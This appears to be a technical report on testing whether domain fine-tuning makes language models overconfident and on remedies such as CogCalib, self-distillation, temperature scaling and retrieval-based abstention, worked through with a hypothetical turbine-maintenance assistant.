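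How confidence is measured can determine how overconfident a model appears. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the right option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as correct. Llama 3 8B chose it 15.6% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged 97.0%, a gap of 81 points. But the probability it assigned to the options it chose averaged 28.0%, little more than the 25% it would get by spreading its probability evenly. Measured that way, the gap is 12 points. For GPT-4o, the two measures of confidence nearly agreed, at 86% and 88%.

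Both figures for Llama are correct. The 81-point gap matters if engineers will see the stated percentage, but a program that holds back low-confidence answers can use the probabilities instead. For comparing arms, probabilities or P(True) seem safer as the main measure, because a model trained on thousands of bare answers may no longer reliably give a percentage when asked. The firm should still collect stated percentages as a second measure and report how often each arm failed to give one.

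### Asking every question twice

Each arm should get every question in two separate conversations. In one, the instructions allow "I don't know" and state the penalty for a wrong answer. In the other, the model has to give its best guess.

The version that allows abstention measures how many confident errors users will see per 100 questions. The forced version makes every arm answer the same questions, so a trained arm can't look overconfident just because it attempted harder ones. If training lowers abstention but leaves the forced gap unchanged, the model's confidence is as trustworthy as before, and raising the threshold for answering should restore abstention. If the forced gap grows, a threshold that worked for the parent model will let more errors through.

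With multiple-choice questions, the tester can force an answer by allowing the model to output only the option letters. When Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with their base models, the medical models' loss rate with three worked examples was 38.2%. It fell to 14.7% when they could output only letters, while their win rate hardly changed. Free-text scoring marked a response wrong if the model repeated the list of options or picked several, so many of the losses were probably failures to follow the format rather than gaps in medical knowledge.

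Some models will decline to answer a free-text question even when told to guess. Those refusals should stay in the results as a separate category. Dropping them would remove the questions on which the model was least confident and make its remaining answers look better than they are.

### Comparing the arms

Because every arm answers the same questions, the comparison can be made question by question, which detects smaller differences. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "made a confident error", the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores questions where both arms had the same outcome. If b is the number of questions on which only the trained arm made a confident error, and c the number on which only the parent did,

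z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a z above about 2 or below −2 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose the parent and a trained arm both make confident errors on the same 150 of 1,000 questions. The trained arm alone makes them on another 50, and the parent alone on another 20. A paired test gives z = (50 − 20)/√(50 + 20), or 3.6, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if training had no effect. A tester who compared only the totals, 200 errors against 170, as if they came from unrelated sets of questions would get a p-value of 0.08 and might conclude that training had no effect.

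A paired bootstrap can test for a difference between the two arms in the overconfidence gap and ECE, which describe a whole set of answers. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the test's 1,000, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the arms on that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Jeong and colleagues used 10,000 samples and counted a difference as real only if the interval excluded zero. If several questions depend on the same fact, the program should draw facts instead of questions, or the interval will be too narrow.

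The firm has to decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. The seven arms other than the parent, four question sets, four ways of reading confidence and two kinds of instruction allow 224 comparisons with the parent, though a few make no sense. If training had changed nothing, about 11 would still be significant at the 5% level, and someone who wanted to block or approve the product could pick the ones that supported their case. Choosing one or two main comparisons avoids most of this problem. For a longer list, Tahermazandarani and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

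A reasonable criterion for the turbine assistant might have two parts. An arm fails if it makes at least one more confident error per 100 untaught questions than the parent when both are allowed to abstain. It also fails if its overconfidence gap is more than three points wider than the parent's when both must answer every question. These thresholds should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The firm may still keep an arm that fails, but someone has to justify keeping it.

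### An example with four doses

Suppose the firm asks 1,000 untaught questions, forces an answer to each, and gets these invented results.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Change from parent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 5 | – |
| 500 | 42% | 62% | 20 | +15 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 64% | 14 | +9 |
| 50,000 | 65% | 68% | 3 | −2 |

Each gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is the typical error that comes from using 1,000 questions instead of all possible ones. If the errors of two arms were unrelated, the difference between their gaps would have a standard error of

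√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

and a 95% interval of about four points either side. Pairing usually makes it narrower.

With 500 examples, the gap is 11 to 19 points wider than the parent's, so this arm fails the three-point criterion. The 5,000-example arm also fails, with an interval of 5 to 13 points. The 50,000-example arm passes, with an interval of −6 to 2 points.

A firm that tested only the parent and the finished model would see accuracy rise from 40% to 65% and the gap shrink from five points to three, a difference well within chance. It would conclude that training on turbine records is harmless. That would be true of its own product but badly wrong for a smaller firm with only 500 records, or for its own next product if it had less material. The four doses also don't locate the peak precisely. The gap might have been even wider at 200 examples or at 1,500, so a firm with about that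 much material should test those amounts.

Mixing in taught questions can hide the effect even at the worst dose. Suppose the 500-example arm gets 98% of taught questions right with 98% confidence, and the firm tests it on 375 taught questions and 125 untaught ones. Its accuracy is then

0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 42 = 84%

and its average confidence is

0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 62 = 89%.

The gap is five points, the same as the parent's, although accuracy has more than doubled. If the test had equal numbers of taught and untaught questions, the gap would be ten points, which is half the gap on the untaught questions alone.

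The standard error of 1.5 points doesn't include differences between training runs. If the gap typically varied by three points from one run to the next, and the firm had trained each arm only once, the difference between the parent and the 5,000-example arm would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. Its interval would be roughly 2 to 16, too wide to conclude that the arm fails. The rise at 500 examples would still be clear, but the fall between 500 and 5,000 would not. Reducing this uncertainty would require more training runs, since adding questions would help little.

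The criterion needs both parts because an arm with a narrow gap can also make more confident errors than its parent. Suppose the parent gives 20 of its 1,000 answers at 90% confidence or more and gets three of them wrong, while the 50,000-example arm gives 400 such answers and gets 40 wrong. Confident errors rise from 0.3 to 4 per 100 questions, although the trained arm's confident answers are slightly more reliable than the parent's.

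### What existing tests cover

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent public test that penalises guessing. Models have no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks the answers. The version that counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking has 3,000 private questions, each asked once, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't fully right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an October rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Artificial Analysis results page lists far lower rates for Google's models, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and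 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates exaggerate some differences and hide others, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Combining the rates with the published net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. In September, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the older question set, 1%.

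The main problem with using AA-Omniscience to study partial training is that it compares finished models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon differ in almost every way, so the 55-point gap between them can't be used to measure the effect of domain training. The test also lets models decline to answer and doesn't ask how confident they are. Since developers don't publish their training data, outsiders can't tell which questions the training covered.

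Some of its questions are public, and a firm could still use them as a good "outside the field" set. But they are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, so a small parent model may get so few right that it has little knowledge to lose.

The clinical study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues is closer to the design in one respect, because it records both abstention and confidence. The table shows how five general models responded to the 500 questions from which the correct option had been removed.

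| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong option | Wrong, with stated confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Llama's figures can't all be right, since the first two should add up to 100% and a model can't make more confident errors than total errors. The other models' figures show why a test needs to measure both abstention and confident errors. A ranking by abstention alone would put GPT-5 near the bottom. It abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it made fewer than half as many confident errors. Its average confidence also fell from 80.9% on the original questions to 69.1% when the right option was removed, so it did react to the change.

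The study probably understates how well the models could recognise the problem. Removing the correct option leaves the description of the patient intact. A model that works out the right treatment but can't find it in the list has enough information, so "none of these" would have been a fairer option than "insufficient information". The method is still useful for making unanswerable questions, because each one matches an answerable question in subject and difficulty. Both versions should include "none of these", so that its presence doesn't give the answer away.

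None of the five models had a specialist version in the test, so the study can't show what domain training does either. Other abstention tests have the same limitation. AbstentionBench includes many kinds of unanswerable question but compares finished models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues, in which even advanced models often failed to abstain when they should have.

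Together, Thakur's, Di Scala's and Rayeed's experiments already cover most of the retrieval half of the design. No public test seems to do the same for fine-tuning.

### Ways to get a misleading result

Leakage usually hides the effect because it turns untaught questions into taught ones. In the case with 500 training examples, if 100 of the 1,000 untaught questions had leaked and the model's confidence on them matched its accuracy, the gap would fall from 20 points to 18. A small leak is therefore unlikely to change the verdict, but leaks aren't always small. Jeong and colleagues had to remove questions that appeared in both the training and test sections of a radiology question collection. They also didn't test one medical model on a set of exam questions because its developers had trained it on part of that set.

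Testers can look for leaks by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the private and public sets. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. That is good evidence against widespread leaking, although one or two models that had trained on the public questions would barely affect the correlation. For a fine-tuned arm, the firm can search its own training data, and it should look for reworded copies as well as exact ones.

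Faulty marking tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose a marking program rejects 5% of right answers, perhaps because the units are written differently. If the parent model gives 20 confident right answers per 100 questions and a trained arm gives 60, the program wrongly counts one of the parent's answers and three of the trained arm's as confident errors. The more accurate arm looks more confidently wrong because it has more right answers to mismark. People should check every confident error in both arms without knowing which arm it came from. They should also check a sample of the answers marked right.

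Questions can be faulty too. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors when it updated AA-Omniscience in October. Numerical answers also need a rule about precision. Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partially correct when the answer is 24.8, and "28.0" as wrong. A firm whose engineers set torque wrenches might want a stricter rule, but it has to choose the rule before it sees which arm benefits.

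Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten confidence groups, accuracy in each group will differ from confidence by chance, and the ECE will be about 0.10 instead of zero. With 1,000 answers, it will be about 0.03. An arm that abstains more gives fewer answers, so it can look worse calibrated for that reason alone. Forcing every arm to answer avoids this, as does using fewer, larger groups. Small samples also make subject-by-subject results less reliable. Some of Jeong's medical image tests had only 25 questions, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of ten percentage points.

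A prompt that suits one arm better than the other can produce a difference that training didn't cause. Jeong's comparison showed how much this can inflate a specialist's accuracy, and the clinical study suggests how much prompts can affect confident errors. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues added a warning that the information might be insufficient and that uncertain answers needed caution, confident errors on the original questions fell from 24.8 to 16.2 per 100 for GPT-4o-mini and from 18.0 to 13.0 for GPT-4o. Even a small drop in confidence can move many answers below an 80% threshold. Average confidence fell by only four points and one point respectively, and the researchers conclude that such warnings don't meaningfully lower it.

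If that warning had been in the parent's prompt alone, a tester would have blamed the difference on fine-tuning. It is safest to run every arm twice, first with a shared prompt that nobody has adjusted for any of them, and then with the best prompt for each. Each arm's best prompt should be chosen after the same number of attempts, on questions that aren't in the test, using a score that penalises wrong answers.

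## Reducing overconfidence after domain training

If the turbine assistant fails its test, the firm can train it differently, adjust its confidence afterwards, or be more selective about when to show an answer. Most remedies lower the assistant's confidence in its answers but barely change the answers themselves. More answers then fall below the confidence level the firm requires to show them, so reducing confident errors usually leaves more questions unanswered.

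### Penalising confidence on known examples

Wang and colleagues found that known examples inflate confidence, but that deleting them didn't reliably help. Their remedy, CogCalib, keeps every example and changes the training loss for the known ones:

loss = −ln q + I × α × penalty

Here q is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and α sets the strength of a penalty that discourages the model from concentrating its probability on one answer. I is 1 for an already known example and 0 for an unknown one. Repeating SliCK's many tries during training would be too slow, so CogCalib counts an example as known when its current loss, −ln q, is no higher than a threshold t. If t were 0.5, the penalty would start once q reached 61%. An unknown example therefore becomes known as the model learns it. CogCalib resets t during training by checking which of a sample of training questions the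 model gets right.

For Llama3-8B, CogCalib cut expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, one version lowered ECE from 0.112 to 0.025, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Penalising every example, or a random selection, lowered accuracy because the penalty interfered with learning examples the model didn't already know. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also found that label smoothing, one of the penalties CogCalib can use, severely damaged models' general language ability when applied in the ordinary way.

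Label smoothing trains a model to leave a little probability on the wrong answers. At Wang's setting for multiple-choice questions, the loss on a training example is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 90%, however often it is right on new questions. Confidence seems to have settled near that level on every task. If all the remaining calibration error was overconfidence, Llama3-8B's average confidence was between 86% and 92% on all five multiple-choice tasks, while its accuracy ranged from 80% to 90%. Confidence near 90% works well for a model that is right nearly that often. But Llama2-13B, trained on OpenBookQA and tested on psychology, was right only 64% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.21, down from 0.30.

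Directly penalizing the model for concentrating probability on few answers worked better outside the trained field. The penalty cut Llama3-8B's expected calibration error on business, culture, history and psychology from 0.18–0.23 to 0.03–0.10.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure abstention, but if confidence now settles around 90%, a firm that shows only answers above 90% would withhold many correct ones and would need a new threshold. CogCalib may also work less well for free-text answers such as torque settings. It sorted known from unknown examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 84% on open-ended ones.

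### Keeping the model near an earlier copy

Self-distillation deals with a different problem, the loss of old facts when new ones interfere with them. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of it as a "teacher" and trained the original on known and unknown facts together, with an extra term in the loss:

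loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word, q_i is the probability the model in training gives it, and λ sets how strongly the teacher holds the model back. (The full version also adjusts how sharply both sets of probabilities peak.) The extra term is zero when the two agree. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but it pays a price for other changes to its outputs.

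The table gives results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, including versions in which Kaplan and colleagues updated only some of the parameters. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each word separately.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | Less than 1.5 points lower | 91% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
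| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, with almost no loss of new ones. Keeping the parameters close to their old values worked much less well, leaving accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%. Kaplan and colleagues explain that the interference lies in particular directions that change the model's outputs, and limiting the overall size of parameter changes doesn't target those directions.

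Updating only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning most new ones. Of 8,000 new facts, it would learn about 80. That could suit a firm that wants fine-tuning to teach a style of answering and retrieval to supply the facts. Without retrieval, the model should ideally decline to answer questions about the rest, but Kaplan's models weren't trained to abstain, so they would probably give wrong answers.

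On the general requests in Alpaca, accuracy on old facts was 85.2% after self-distillation and 79.5% after ordinary training, and another model judging the replies slightly preferred those from self-distillation. Attention-only training had the highest accuracy on old facts, at 86.0%, but the judge ranked its replies below those from ordinary training.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. A teacher copied from an overconfident parent would presumably keep the model as overconfident as the parent, and might block the improvement that Xiao's models got from domain training. The teacher may also have already stopped saying "I don't know", since a few short answers were enough to make Pletenev's model stop.

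Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea directly to confidence in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They found that ECE reaches its minimum early in training, then rises while accuracy improves only slightly, including when Llama3-8B is fine-tuned on school science questions. They use held-out questions to pick an early version of the model, freeze it, and penalise later versions for moving away from its predictions. They report better calibration than earlier methods on image classification and multiple-choice questions. If the parent was preference-trained, an early version of the specialist seems a better anchor than the parent, because some domain training may already have reduced the parent's overconfidence.

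### Rescaling confidence after training

Temperature scaling needs no retraining. Before a model gives probabilities, it gives each option i a score z_i. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature (T) above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the options and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. The developer chooses the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on held-out questions. Changing T doesn't change which option scores highest, so the model's answers stay the same.

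The invented system from the first section gave 70 answers at 90% confidence, 46 of them right, and 20 at 60%, 8 of them right. If each question had two options, T = 4.4 would lower the two confidence levels to 62% and 52%. Average confidence would fall from 83% to 60%, the same as accuracy, and ECE would drop from 0.233 to about 0.055. AUROC would stay at 0.59 because the first group would still rank above the second, and answers within each group would still have equal confidence.

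The effect on unanswered questions depends on k, the harm of a wrong answer measured in right answers:

- At k = 1, the system should answer above 50%. It still gives all 90 answers, including the 20 that are right only 40% of the time, and its score stays at 18.
- At k = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the system answers nothing. Its score rises from −26 to 0, but it withholds 70 answers that it would have shown before, and 46 of those were right.

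Temperature scaling can stop a system from doing harm without making it better at choosing which questions to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling, but this is exactly true only when each question has two options. Suppose there are four, and one answer has a probability of 67%, with the rest spread evenly over the other three. At T = 2 it falls to 45%, while an answer at 51% with the other 49% on one alternative stays above 50%. The two answers switch order because of how the remaining probability was spread, not because of new information about which answer is right. In tests on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that rescaling improved one overconfident model's ECE and left its AUROC nearly unchanged.

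The choice of questions used to fit T matters even more for a partly trained model, because no single T suits both the questions it was taught and those it wasn't. The turbine assistant trained on 500 examples was 98% confident and 98% accurate on taught questions, but 62% confident and 42% accurate on untaught ones. Fitting T on the taught questions would give 1, which leaves confidence unchanged. With four options per question, the untaught ones need a T of about 2, but that would lower confidence on the taught ones to about 79%. A firm that showed only answers above 90% confidence would then withhold the answers to taught questions, which are 98% accurate.

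Wang and colleagues compared CogCalib with temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature, T, on questions from the training task and then tested it elsewhere. The table gives Llama3-8B's ECE.

| Trained and fitted on | Tested on | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 |
| OpenBookQA | Psychology | 0.234 | 0.213 |
| HotpotQA | Law | 0.288 | 0.214 |
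| HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | 0.127 | 0.407 |
| Medical exam questions | Health | 0.165 | 0.368 |
| Medical exam questions | ARC-Challenge | 0.069 | 0.586 |

The last result must be mostly underconfidence. The model was right 73.6% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.264 of its error. A confidence threshold would have withheld many right answers. The HotpotQA and medical models had trained on free-text answers, whose confidence Wang and colleagues calculated differently, so some of these failures are probably due to the change of format rather than the change of field.

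Something similar happens outside language models. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted constants on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings because the constants were below 1, which pushed every prediction towards the extremes.

Even on OpenBookQA, the gain was small. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that once a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise, and rescaling can't add information that the scores lack.

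### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to teach the model how much confidence to state. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked a model each training question ten times and took its most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with the same level of agreement across the ten tries were right. If answers that came up eight times in ten were right 55% of the time, the model learned to state about 55% confidence in such an answer.

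Researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on a mix of academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on new questions from those fields and on three other question sets.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
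| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Unlike temperature scaling, the training improved AUROC, and it did so in every field. The gains carried over to medicine and law but were far smaller there, and calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Training the model to judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right, as well as to state its confidence as a number, lowered ECE to 0.15 in both medicine and law. It also lowered ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.13, which was still higher than before any training.

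Training hardly changed accuracy, so a model with well-calibrated confidence may leave many questions unanswered. On school mathematics, the untrained model stated roughly 90% confidence, which with an ECE of 0.75 implies that it was right only about 15% of the time. After training, its average confidence must have been close to 15%. If it answered only when its confidence was above 75%, it would leave most of these questions unanswered, which is appropriate because it would get most of them wrong.

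Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked into what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Across models and datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. (The models stated a number before training, whereas afterwards Yax and colleagues read the prediction from the network, so some of the rise could come from the change of method.)

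The researchers compared predicted accuracy with both consistency and real accuracy. Consistency is 1 if a model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. For one model trained and tested on different medical topics, predicted accuracy correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with real accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, it correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with real accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic faced science or medical questions, their predictions again followed consistency. The closer a question was to the training material, the better the predictions matched real accuracy.

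If a model always gives 30 newton metres for a bolt that needs 45, the spread of its answers can't distinguish this mistake from a fact it knows well. Near the training material, the model can learn that it tends to do badly on such questions, but elsewhere it has no record of its mistakes to learn from. This is a problem for partial domain training, which can produce such consistent mistakes. Pletenev's model, for example, kept answering "Alençon".

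Suppose the turbine assistant answers 100 untaught questions. It is consistent on 60 of them, with 45 right and 15 wrong, and inconsistent on 40, with 16 right and 24 wrong. Withholding the inconsistent answers avoids 24 errors but also loses 16 right answers. The 15 consistent errors remain. If the assistant gives all 60 consistent answers the same confidence, no confidence threshold can remove those errors without also removing the 45 right answers. Catching them requires outside evidence, such as a document or an engineer's assessment.

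Yax's experiments used multiple-choice questions answered without step-by-step reasoning and did not include the largest models, so better models may have better signals to use. Steyvers's results still fit the same account. His method uses the training fields to convert consistency to accuracy, and this conversion could be inaccurate in a field where the model's consistent answers are wrong more often. Without the conversion, ECE on the trained fields was between 0.25 and 0.40.

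Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for accurate confidence, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models kept giving the same few high confidence scores. They rarely gave wrong answers low scores, so the reward had little to reinforce. Supervised training beforehand, to widen the range of scores, improved both calibration and AUROC. *CALIBER* (2026) reports better calibration outside the trained field than most other methods, but still describes calibration there as a challenge.

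A more targeted remedy lowers confidence only when an error looks likely. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a small detector that reads a model's internal state and dampens parts of the model's attention when it finds signs of a confident mistake. On mathematics problems, one version cut ECE from 21.9% to 9.2%, but it also made the model lose confidence in 5.1% of the right answers it had been confident in. If the firm withheld every answer without confidence, it would lose about five of every hundred right answers it used to show. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a partly trained specialist.

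The firm should fit or check its chosen method on the finished model. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether confidence measures keep up as a model learns, using questions that one version got right and another got wrong. For one model, measuring confidence by the consistency of its answers gave an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions, about the same as a method trained on the versions being tested (0.890). On the questions whose answers had changed, the consistency measure scored 0.760 and the trained method 0.825. Methods trained only on earlier versions also fell short. A good overall score can therefore hide outdated confidence on questions whose answers changed in the latest training.

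### Deciding when a retrieval system should answer

A retrieval system can check outside evidence and answer only when the retrieved text is sufficient, but on MuSiQue this rule would leave about 55% of questions unanswered. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still got 35% to 62% of questions right when the text was insufficient, often because they already knew the answer or the text filled in one missing step.

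They therefore combined two signals. A small model classified the text as sufficient or not, and the answering model estimated the probability that its own answer was right. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used both to predict the risk of error, and the system abstained when that risk exceeded a cut-off. Adjusting the cut-off changes how many questions the system answers.

This raised the share of answers that were right by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone at the same coverage. The gain was over five points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of questions. Per 100 questions, that means three or four more right answers and as many fewer wrong ones, with about 30 still unanswered. Gemma 27B showed no gain on MuSiQue. It was right so rarely (18.4%) that its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

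Joren and colleagues also tried to teach models to abstain by fine-tuning them on examples whose answer was "I don't know". The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, and Mistral gave fewer right answers as it abstained more. A separate check seems better for now, particularly since the firm can adjust it without any retraining.

CERTA, a certainty-aware system from Di Scala and colleagues, relies on instructions instead, including a score for how similar the passage and the question are in meaning. A more elaborate version also scores the draft answer against the question and the passage, but it produced slightly fewer "I don't know" replies than the simpler one. Similarity is a weak measure of whether a passage contains enough information to answer the question. For example, a passage about goldfish can still be similar to a question about their memory after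 the sentence with the answer is deleted.

With GPT-4.1, CERTA withheld 13 confident answers on incomplete passages and 10 on relevant ones. If we generously assume that the 13 were all wrong and the 10 all right, withholding them is worthwhile once k exceeds about 0.8 when the two kinds of passage are equally common, or about 7 when nine passages in ten are relevant. These break-even points are rough, since the test had only 30 questions, six of them factual, but they show why a firm whose document store has few gaps has less to gain from a cautious model than one whose store has many.
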